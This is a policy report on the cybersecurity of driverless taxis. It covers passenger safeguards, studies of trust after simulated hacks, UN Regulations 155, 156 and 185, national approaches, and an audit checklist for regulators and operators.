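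*Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* (Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers sat in a simulated robotaxi with a tablet that had an SOS function. In one simulated attack, the tablet froze and showed a ransom demand. A real attack of that kind could disable the SOS function when the passenger needed it, so the stop control should be a physical button connected to the taxi's safe controller. The button should request a stop at the nearest safe place, because an immediate stop could leave her in the middle lane. At 50 km/h, a taxi that takes 30 seconds to find a place travels about 400 metres, so a light should confirm at once that the button has worked.

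The doors need a mechanical release that works without power, so that passengers can always get out. This matters especially in Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's taxis, which have no steering wheel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. The News Wheel reports that Waymo's cars wouldn't move with a door open. If a simple circuit enforces that rule independently of the driving software, a passenger can keep a stopped taxi from moving by opening a door. Whether she should get out depends on where the taxi has stopped, because standing on a motorway is usually more dangerous than staying in the car.

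An attacker who controls the cabin speakers can pretend to be support staff, so passengers should be able to verify the voice by calling back from their own phones, over a connection that doesn't run through the car. Waymo offers a support option in its app and a button that calls 911 and alerts support. If the attacker has broken into the operator's servers, the app may be unreliable too, and it is safer to dial the emergency number on the phone's keypad.

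### How people react to a suspected hack

Alam and colleagues came closest to testing the diverted taxi. Fifty people sat in the passenger seat of a simulator and took three rides of about five miles through a virtual Coventry, in varying order. One ride was normal, one changed route without explanation, and one had the ransom demand. After each ride, they rated it from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Normal ride | Changed route | Ransom demand |
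|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived safety** | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| **Trust** | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| **Confidence in privacy** | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| **Perceived risk** | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| **Intention to use the service** | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

The changed route lowered trust somewhat less than the ransom demand did, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, no ride included an authorised detour without an explanation, so the ratings may show how people react to any unexplained detour. If so, an operator that diverts a taxi on police orders without telling the passenger would lose as much trust as one whose taxi was hacked. The participants were also mostly under 31, and 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate.

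Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, studied what the company does after a cyberattack. In their first experiment, 163 people in the UK read a good review of a fictional self-driving car and watched a video of a trip in it. At the end of the trip, the dashboard malfunctioned, and the researchers told participants that this was a cyberattack. Average trust in the car fell from 80 out of 100 after the review to 34 at the end. Before the experiment, participants had rated their trust in self-driving cars generally at 37, so the attack may mainly have undone the effect of the review.

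Half of them read that the company had contained the attack, reported it, promptly informed its customers and offered compensation. Their final trust averaged about 44, compared with 25 among those who read that it had done none of this. Because the experiment combined all these measures, it can't isolate the effect of informing customers. Further experiments in the UK and Japan gave broadly similar results. The car's security rating made no significant difference to final trust in the first experiment.

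UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025) makes the stronger claim that most people tested would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. Ratings collected minutes after a video are weak evidence of a lasting decision. Phil Morgan, the Cardiff psychologist behind the claim, more usefully points out that airlines brief passengers for unlikely emergencies, while robotaxi passengers just type in a destination.

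Research on drivers supports him. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* describes an experiment in which 50 people drove a medium heavy-duty vehicle on a road and its instrument display was attacked. Drivers took 30 seconds on average to react if they had no warning, 16 seconds if they knew an attack was possible, and 7.5 seconds if they had also received simple instructions. Everyone with instructions stopped. *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* (Petkac, 2026) reports that trained drivers in a simulator paid more attention to signs of an attack and controlled the car more steadily. Passengers have no controls to practise with, but they could learn in 20 seconds where the stop button and the door release are.

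An operator shouldn't count on passengers to notice a quiet attack. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, gave 38 drivers in a simulated automated car two kinds of failure. The drivers took control more often after a ransom message than after the turn signals silently disappeared from the displays. A smooth diversion is also silent, and a passenger who is reading or doesn't know the city is particularly likely to miss it.

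The only evidence on people in other cars is a press account of simulator work at Georgia Tech. Combs reports that drivers are more careful and keep a safe distance when they know nearby vehicles may have been hacked, and that drivers who aren't warned still adjust fairly well. He gives no sample size. In his own session, he hung back behind an erratic car, then accelerated past it. An outside warning light on a taxi that may have been hacked might help the traffic behind it, but a robber could also use the light to identify a passenger in trouble.

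Because most first alarms are false, an operator that told passengers about every one would frighten many of them for nothing. A better first message is a question, such as "This stop wasn't in your booking. Did you ask for it?" It alarms few people, and a "no" makes one innocent explanation unlikely. If a second check also fails, the notice should be explicit and include instructions:

> We can't confirm who is directing this taxi. It is stopping on Mill Street. Keep your seat belt on until it stops, then get out on the pavement side. If the door doesn't open, pull the red handle and call the emergency number from your own phone.

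An attacker could send the same message to lure a passenger out of the taxi at a place he has chosen. The message should therefore go to her phone as well as the cabin screen and include a second secret word that the app showed her at booking. The operator never sent this word to the taxi, so an attacker who controls only the taxi won't know it.

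## What regulators can demand and check

A regulator can demand access to the manufacturer's test results and to the servers that direct the taxis, which passengers can't get. What the regulator learns depends on how much it checks for itself rather than accepting the manufacturer's word.

### Security approval under UN Regulation No. 155

In Europe, Japan and many other markets, a manufacturer needs a security approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out the procedure. UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. A national approval authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, examines the manufacturer in four steps:

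1. The manufacturer describes how it finds, rates and treats security risks, from development until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. It signs a declaration that these processes are in place and that it will maintain them. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to three years.
2. The authority checks documents about the particular vehicle type, including the risk assessment, the protections, the test results and the management of suppliers.
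3. The authority tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, alone or together with the manufacturer. The sample concentrates on risks rated high in the risk assessment.
4. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The authority verifies the report and can demand repairs.

The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete or if the manufacturer did too little testing or provided too little information. The authority can also withdraw an approval later.

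| | What the authority inspects | What it largely takes on the manufacturer's word |
|---|---|---|
| **Security management** | Descriptions and demonstrations of the processes | That staff will follow them for the next three years |
| **Risk assessment** | The document, and whether it covers the regulation's list of threats | The individual ratings, unless the authority challenges them |
| **Protections** | A tested sample | The rest, supported by the manufacturer's own tests |
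| **Suppliers** | Records of how the manufacturer manages them | What the suppliers' code does |
| **Attacks in service** | The yearly report | That the report leaves nothing out |

The sampling rule has a weakness, because the manufacturer writes the risk assessment that guides it. If the manufacturer rates a stolen dispatcher login as a low risk, the authority may never test for one. The regulation also allows tests of other risks, so the authority should test a few low-rated risks chosen at random.

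The regulation's list of threats is long, but it covers some kinds of compromise much better than others:

| Kind of compromise | Examples on the list | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered system** | Malware, forged updates, stolen signing keys, parts built to enable an attack | Triggers planted in training data |
| **Forged command** | Impersonated messages, replayed messages, staff who abuse their access to servers | Weak security at a separate company that operates the vehicle |
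| **Manipulated input** | False satellite signals, imaginary vehicles, interference with sensors | Deceptive signs and printed patches |
| **Bargain** | None | Offers and threats to negotiating software |

Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk", so an authority can still ask about threats that are not on the checklist. But an authority that relies on the checklist alone will not discover that a manufacturer has never considered hidden triggers, because the checklist omits them.

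For taxis, the most important gap concerns the operator. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle documents, summarises a British presentation of April 2026 on this problem. Manufacturers have to manage risks from their suppliers, but a taxi company is a customer. An intruder in its dispatch office could therefore send the vehicle unauthorised requests without anyone having broken the regulation. The UK proposed that manufacturers identify the risks operators create and tell operators the minimum protections their workstations need. That would help, but it is weaker than inspecting whether operators have those protections in place.

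A manufacturer can get its management certificate from one country's authority and its vehicle approval from another's, so neither authority may have all the relevant information. In the same round of meetings, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed requiring the same authority to issue both. Germany also asked who keeps vehicles safe if their manufacturer goes out of business. An operator can partly protect itself by contract, for example by having a third party hold the source code and the means to sign updates, but this adds another organisation that could misuse them.

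### Updates and software numbers under Regulation No. 156

A vehicle's software can change many times during a certificate's three-year term, so UN Regulation No. 156 requires a second certificate for how the manufacturer manages updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* names ISO 24089 as the closest industry standard.

The manufacturer has to record which software and hardware versions each approved system uses, along with data for checking that nobody has altered the software. Before each update, the manufacturer works out which vehicles the update fits and whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. The vehicle must accept only genuine updates, and it must return to the previous version or a safe state if an update fails.

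Inspectors can identify the approved software by a number called the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the regulation's number. Steering is covered by Regulation No. 79, so its software number is R79SWIN. If an update changes the steering software in a way that matters for approval, the manufacturer assigns a new number. Inspectors can read the number through a standard port. If the vehicle doesn't store the number, they rely on the manufacturer's declaration of which software versions belong to which approval.

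Altered software can still carry the approved RXSWIN, so the number is much weaker evidence than attestation. The regulation requires manufacturers to protect the number from tampering, but the inspector should also compare digests from the vehicle with those in the manufacturer's records.

Checking a few vehicles isn't enough if an attacker has altered only part of a fleet. Suppose 10 of 1,000 taxis have altered software. An inspector who picks 20 at random has about an 18% chance of finding at least one, and would need to check about 260 for a 95% chance. Requesting an attestation quote from every taxi would be quicker.

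The manufacturer also decides whether an update is important enough to report. That judgment is fairly easy for a new radio menu and hard for a retrained driving model, where every weight may have changed slightly. An authority should ask the manufacturer for a list of the updates it chose not to report and its reasons.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulations 155 and 156 cover vehicle security and updates, not whether vehicles can drive themselves safely. Governments adopted rules on safe self-driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

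They adopted two texts because they work under two treaties. The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals, and the parallel global technical regulation to a 1998 agreement that includes the US and China. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country then starts its own process to put all or part of the global text into national law, and can give written notice if it finds that it cannot.

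The UN Regulation was not yet in force in October 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force would take roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News may have meant the wait for the formal notice, which came five weeks after the vote. The notice still puts the number 185 in square brackets and calls the text a draft. A supplier's claim that a vehicle is "approved under Regulation No. 185" is premature until the regulation takes effect.

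The rules rest on five kinds of evidence:

- **Safety management.** Auditors examine how the manufacturer handles safety over the system's whole life.
- **A safety case.** Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
- **Credible testing.** The manufacturer has to show that its test environments, including simulators, are good enough to rely on. For braking, it could repeat some simulated stops on a track and compare the distances.
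- **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer investigates safety problems on the road, reports them to authorities and uses what it learns to update its analysis.
- **A data recorder.** The vehicle stores safety-relevant data and makes them available for oversight.

A safety case for the taxi might claim that no single employee can change its destination while a passenger is aboard. The argument would be that the taxi itself checks each order to change destination for two signatures. The evidence could include a track test in which the taxi rejected orders with only one signature, a review of the code that makes the check, and records of who holds the signing keys. A regulator can then challenge each part. If one administrator can create new dispatcher accounts, for example, the claim is false because that person can produce both signatures.

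Safety cases suit such questions because the manufacturer has to explain why its tests are relevant. But the manufacturer also chooses the claims, so even an honest, well-supported safety case can omit the most important one. Before reading the safety case, a reviewer should list the most worrying ways to misuse the vehicle, then check whether the document addresses each one.

The new rules contain few fixed tests. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a co-chair of the drafting group cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes sense for driving, because no short list of tests represents traffic and developers could tune a system to any list. However, two authorities may judge the same evidence differently. Since countries recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer could apply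 where it expects the least strict review. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes explanations and examples meant to make interpretation more consistent, including guidance on simulators and confirmatory tests.

These rules cover security less than safety. NHTSA's summary of the draft global text lists six subjects, none of which is cybersecurity. The text contains some cyber and software requirements, since a UN task force reviewed them in April, but the detailed security procedure is still in Regulation No. 155. The safety and security examinations need to share their findings because an attacker can choose when a part fails. An argument that a taxi stops safely when its camera fails depends on the failure being random, but an attacker might blind the camera when the taxi is on a railway crossing.

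The data recorder may not explain the diversion either. An older UN rule for lane-keeping systems requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, requests a human driver or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Such a recorder could show that the taxi stopped normally but not who sent the new destination, so investigators would still need the operator's logs.

### Remote operation and remote termination

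The new rules are vague about people who influence the vehicle remotely. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* counts 19 references to remote activities in the UN text, which defines only one of them, "remote termination". The British presentation says the regulation lets an operator end automated driving remotely. If the car has no driver, a person or system must then bring it to a safe stop, so an attacker who gained this ability could strand a fleet without controlling the steering.

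The drafters hadn't agreed on what the other terms mean. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean that a human helps with a decision, such as when to change lanes, while the system continues to do all the driving. Tesla's staff can also drive a car directly at low speed, which doesn't fit that description. An operator shouldn't wait for a better definition, because it can already state in its safety case exactly which orders its staff can send and what the taxi does if they send a bad one.

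France has gone further in regulating the people who operate these systems. According to DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, a remote operator needs an authorisation and a driving licence for the vehicle's category. The rules also create a separate supervisor role to check that operators follow the procedures. A supervisor who reads the logs could notice that a dispatcher keeps sending taxis to the same unbooked address.

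### Self-certification and the Cybercab query

American manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without federal approval. NHTSA can later buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. States can also require their own permits, as California does for robotaxis.

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. In an audit query, the agency asks a manufacturer for information to check whether it has met its legal duties. The Los Angeles Times linked the query to the vehicle's launch. The query is not a finding that Tesla did anything wrong. However, passengers can be riding in a vehicle before the regulator knows how the manufacturer justified selling it. Under type approval, an authority would have asked for this information before the first sale.

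Many federal vehicle safety standards assume that a human sits at the controls. NHTSA has studied how 81 of them apply to unusual designs, including automated vehicles. Even full compliance would be little evidence that a car is secure against hacking, because no federal standard sets cybersecurity requirements for cars.

Self-certification lets manufacturers introduce improvements faster and lets the regulator spend its time on vehicles that cause problems. It works well for properties such as seat belt strength, which NHTSA can test on any car it buys. But buying a taxi doesn't give the agency access to the dispatch server, the update keys or the training data, so self-certification works badly for security.

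American incident reporting is similarly limited because it concerns crashes. NHTSA asked in 2026 to renew a streamlined version of its automated-driving reporting requirements for three years. A taxi that takes its passenger to the wrong place without crashing may never appear in these reports, so regulators should also require reports of unexplained diversions and confirmed unauthorised commands.

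Approval before sale is the better model for security, provided that the authority keeps checking afterwards, because software and attackers change and an approval quickly goes out of date. Type approval for keys, update systems and command channels would work best combined with the power to inspect the operator without warning once the service is running.

### British, European and Chinese rules

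Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals most directly with the operator gap. It creates separate responsibilities for the company that answers for how the vehicle drives and for the licensed operator that runs journeys without a human driver. The act makes it a crime in some circumstances to withhold safety information from the regulator or to provide false information. That makes the manufacturer's statements more credible, though it won't deter a criminal who has broken into the manufacturer's systems. The government's timetable allowed pilot services from spring 2026 and scheduled full implementation for the second half of 2027.

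The EU has approved fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) since before the UN rules existed. Manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year, enough for a fleet the size of Waymo's in the Bay Area but not for a mass-market car.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift that limit for one use, automated valet parking. A car may then park itself at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the parking requirements, even if someone else operates the system. If the car relies on outside information, such as data from sensors in the car park, the manufacturer must also ensure that this information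 is secure.

The amendment requires the manufacturer's safety management to extend to every organisation involved in putting the system into use, for example through contracts. This gives an authority a reason to ask for the contract with a taxi company and check whether it covers dispatcher logins, though it doesn't replace a security inspection of the company.

China has a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and lorries with level 3 or level 4 systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, with or without a human ready to take over. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the global draft with more detailed provisions. Chinese inspectors may therefore have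 less room for interpretation than European ones, but a detailed test helps only against dangers that its writers anticipated.

### When the regulator distrusts the manufacturer

All these procedures need some cooperation from the manufacturer, which is a problem if the manufacturer is the suspect, as in the Newag case. A company that had built a secret lock into its trains would be unlikely to list it in its risk assessment.

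The US restricts manufacturers by origin. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans passenger vehicles whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to connectivity hardware in model year 2030. The rule also stops manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control from selling connected vehicles in the US, wherever they build them. Companies can apply for an authorisation.

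In June 2026, the department reportedly refused one to Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by the Chinese group Geely. Polestar had warned that the draft rule would block even its cars built in South Carolina. Inspecting the factory or the code could not settle such a case, because the objection is to who controls the company.

Waymo's Ojai taxis are harder to classify. Zeekr, another Geely brand, builds the base vehicle in China. Waymo has said that Zeekr supplies it without connectivity equipment and that Waymo installs the driving system in the US. If so, the manufacturer lacks the most obvious remote channel to the vehicle. An inspector could check this by searching a delivered vehicle for antennas and SIM cards and measuring its radio signals in a shielded room. These checks would not rule out a hidden function in the brake or battery software that acts on a certain date, because such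 a function, like the alleged Newag locks, would need no radio command.

The best argument for origin bans is that the manufacturer can change a vehicle after it has been inspected. The manufacturer holds the keys used to sign updates, and its government may be able to force it to use them. Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A planted trigger may also be impossible to find in practice, and a whole fleet could stop at once in a political crisis. Supporters of bans therefore argue that regulators should not wait for proof of sabotage, because it would come too late to prevent the harm.

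Supporters of technical inspection reply that a vehicle's country of origin is a poor measure of its security. The Jeep that researchers stopped on a highway was an American brand, and the consultants who compared electric buses for Copenhagen's transport agency found no grounds to call the Chinese ones less secure in general. A ban also does not fix any vulnerabilities in the remaining vehicles. It raises prices, risks retaliation, and is hard to apply to a car with parts and code from a dozen countries.

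Inspection is good at finding careless mistakes that outsiders can exploit, while a ban addresses the risk that the manufacturer's government will order it to tamper with its vehicles. A regulator worried about such orders can restrict the parts that would carry them out, mainly the driving software, update servers and signing keys, without restricting others, such as doors and seats. It can also require every update to wait on a server that the operator controls, as Ruter arranged for its buses. Neither measure removes malicious code already on board at delivery, so a ban on some manufacturers may still be justified for vehicles whose sudden loss would endanger a city.

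### Aviation, rail and shipping

Rules for other kinds of transport regulate operators more closely than road rules do. European aviation security rules, for example, cover airlines as well as manufacturers. But there is no mature method for approving a controller trained by machine learning in any kind of transport.

| | Main rules | Evidence required | Learned components | Status in late 2026 |
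|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation (EU)** | Airworthiness security requirements; Part-IS for organisations | Security assessment and tests of the aircraft; audited security management at manufacturers and airlines | Ordinary certification traces software to written requirements, which is hard for a trained network; the EU regulator proposed specific guidance in 2025 | Part-IS in force since February 2026; methods for learned components still developing |
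| **Rail (EU)** | Common safety method for risk assessment; CENELEC standards for signalling, software and cybersecurity | Hazard records and a safety case, with review by an independent assessor | No established route for safety-critical control; conventional train protection can limit what a learned system may do | Safety method in force; cybersecurity specification applies mainly through contracts |
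| **Shipping** | International code for autonomous ships; industry rules E26 and E27 for cyber resilience | Risk assessment, design documents, tests and surveys | General safety goals, without a detailed method for verifying a network | Cyber rules apply to ships ordered since July 2024; timetable foresees a voluntary code from 2026 and a mandatory one from 2032 |

Robotaxis would benefit from an independent assessor like the one used in rail. An assessor paid by the manufacturer still has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should be able to reject the manufacturer's choice and speak to the assessor in private.

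### An audit list

A regulator or an operator can use the following list to audit a driverless taxi service. The auditor should choose which vehicles, trips and dates to check, because a company that knows them beforehand can prepare for the checks. A policy document alone is not enough to answer any of the questions.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| **Who can change the route, the doors or the software?** | A command inventory that matches an engineer's list of the antennas, ports and SIM cards in a randomly chosen taxi |
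| **Can one employee divert a taxi with a passenger aboard?** | A live test in which the taxi rejects an order with one signature, and a list of who can create accounts |
| **Whose keys does the taxi trust?** | Certificates read from the vehicle, records of who holds the private keys, and the results of a revocation drill |
| **Does every taxi run the approved software and model?** | Fresh attestation quotes from the whole fleet, which the auditor compares with the approved digests |
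| **Which updates did no authority examine?** | The full update record, with the reason for each decision not to report |
| **What has anyone proved about the driving model?** | The proof, the digest of the weights it covers, its assumptions, the unsolved cases and a second verifier's result |
| **Could the model contain a hidden trigger?** | Records of the training data, and the testers' results on copies that another team secretly poisoned |
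| **Does the taxi handle both deceptive and genuine signs?** | Track results for both kinds, with control runs and signs that the developers had never seen |
| **What may the taxi negotiate?** | The written mandate, a test of the program that enforces it, and payments that match the log of deals |
| **Can the safety layer overrule a hostile driving computer?** | A track test in which the driving computer keeps sending dangerous commands and the taxi still stops |
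| **Would staff notice a real alarm?** | False alarms per thousand trips, and the timed results of an unannounced drill |
| **What happens when the network fails?** | A test with the connection cut on a busy route, and a rehearsed plan for stopping the fleet in stages |
| **Can the passenger stop the taxi, get out and reach a human?** | A demonstration by someone new to the taxi, with the cabin screen off and no electrical power to the doors |
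| **What could the manufacturer do against the operator's wishes?** | An outside laboratory's review of the firmware, a radio test in a shielded room, and the contract terms on updates |
| **Could an investigator explain an unplanned stop?** | The auditor's own reconstruction of a random trip from the logs, with the sender of every instruction |
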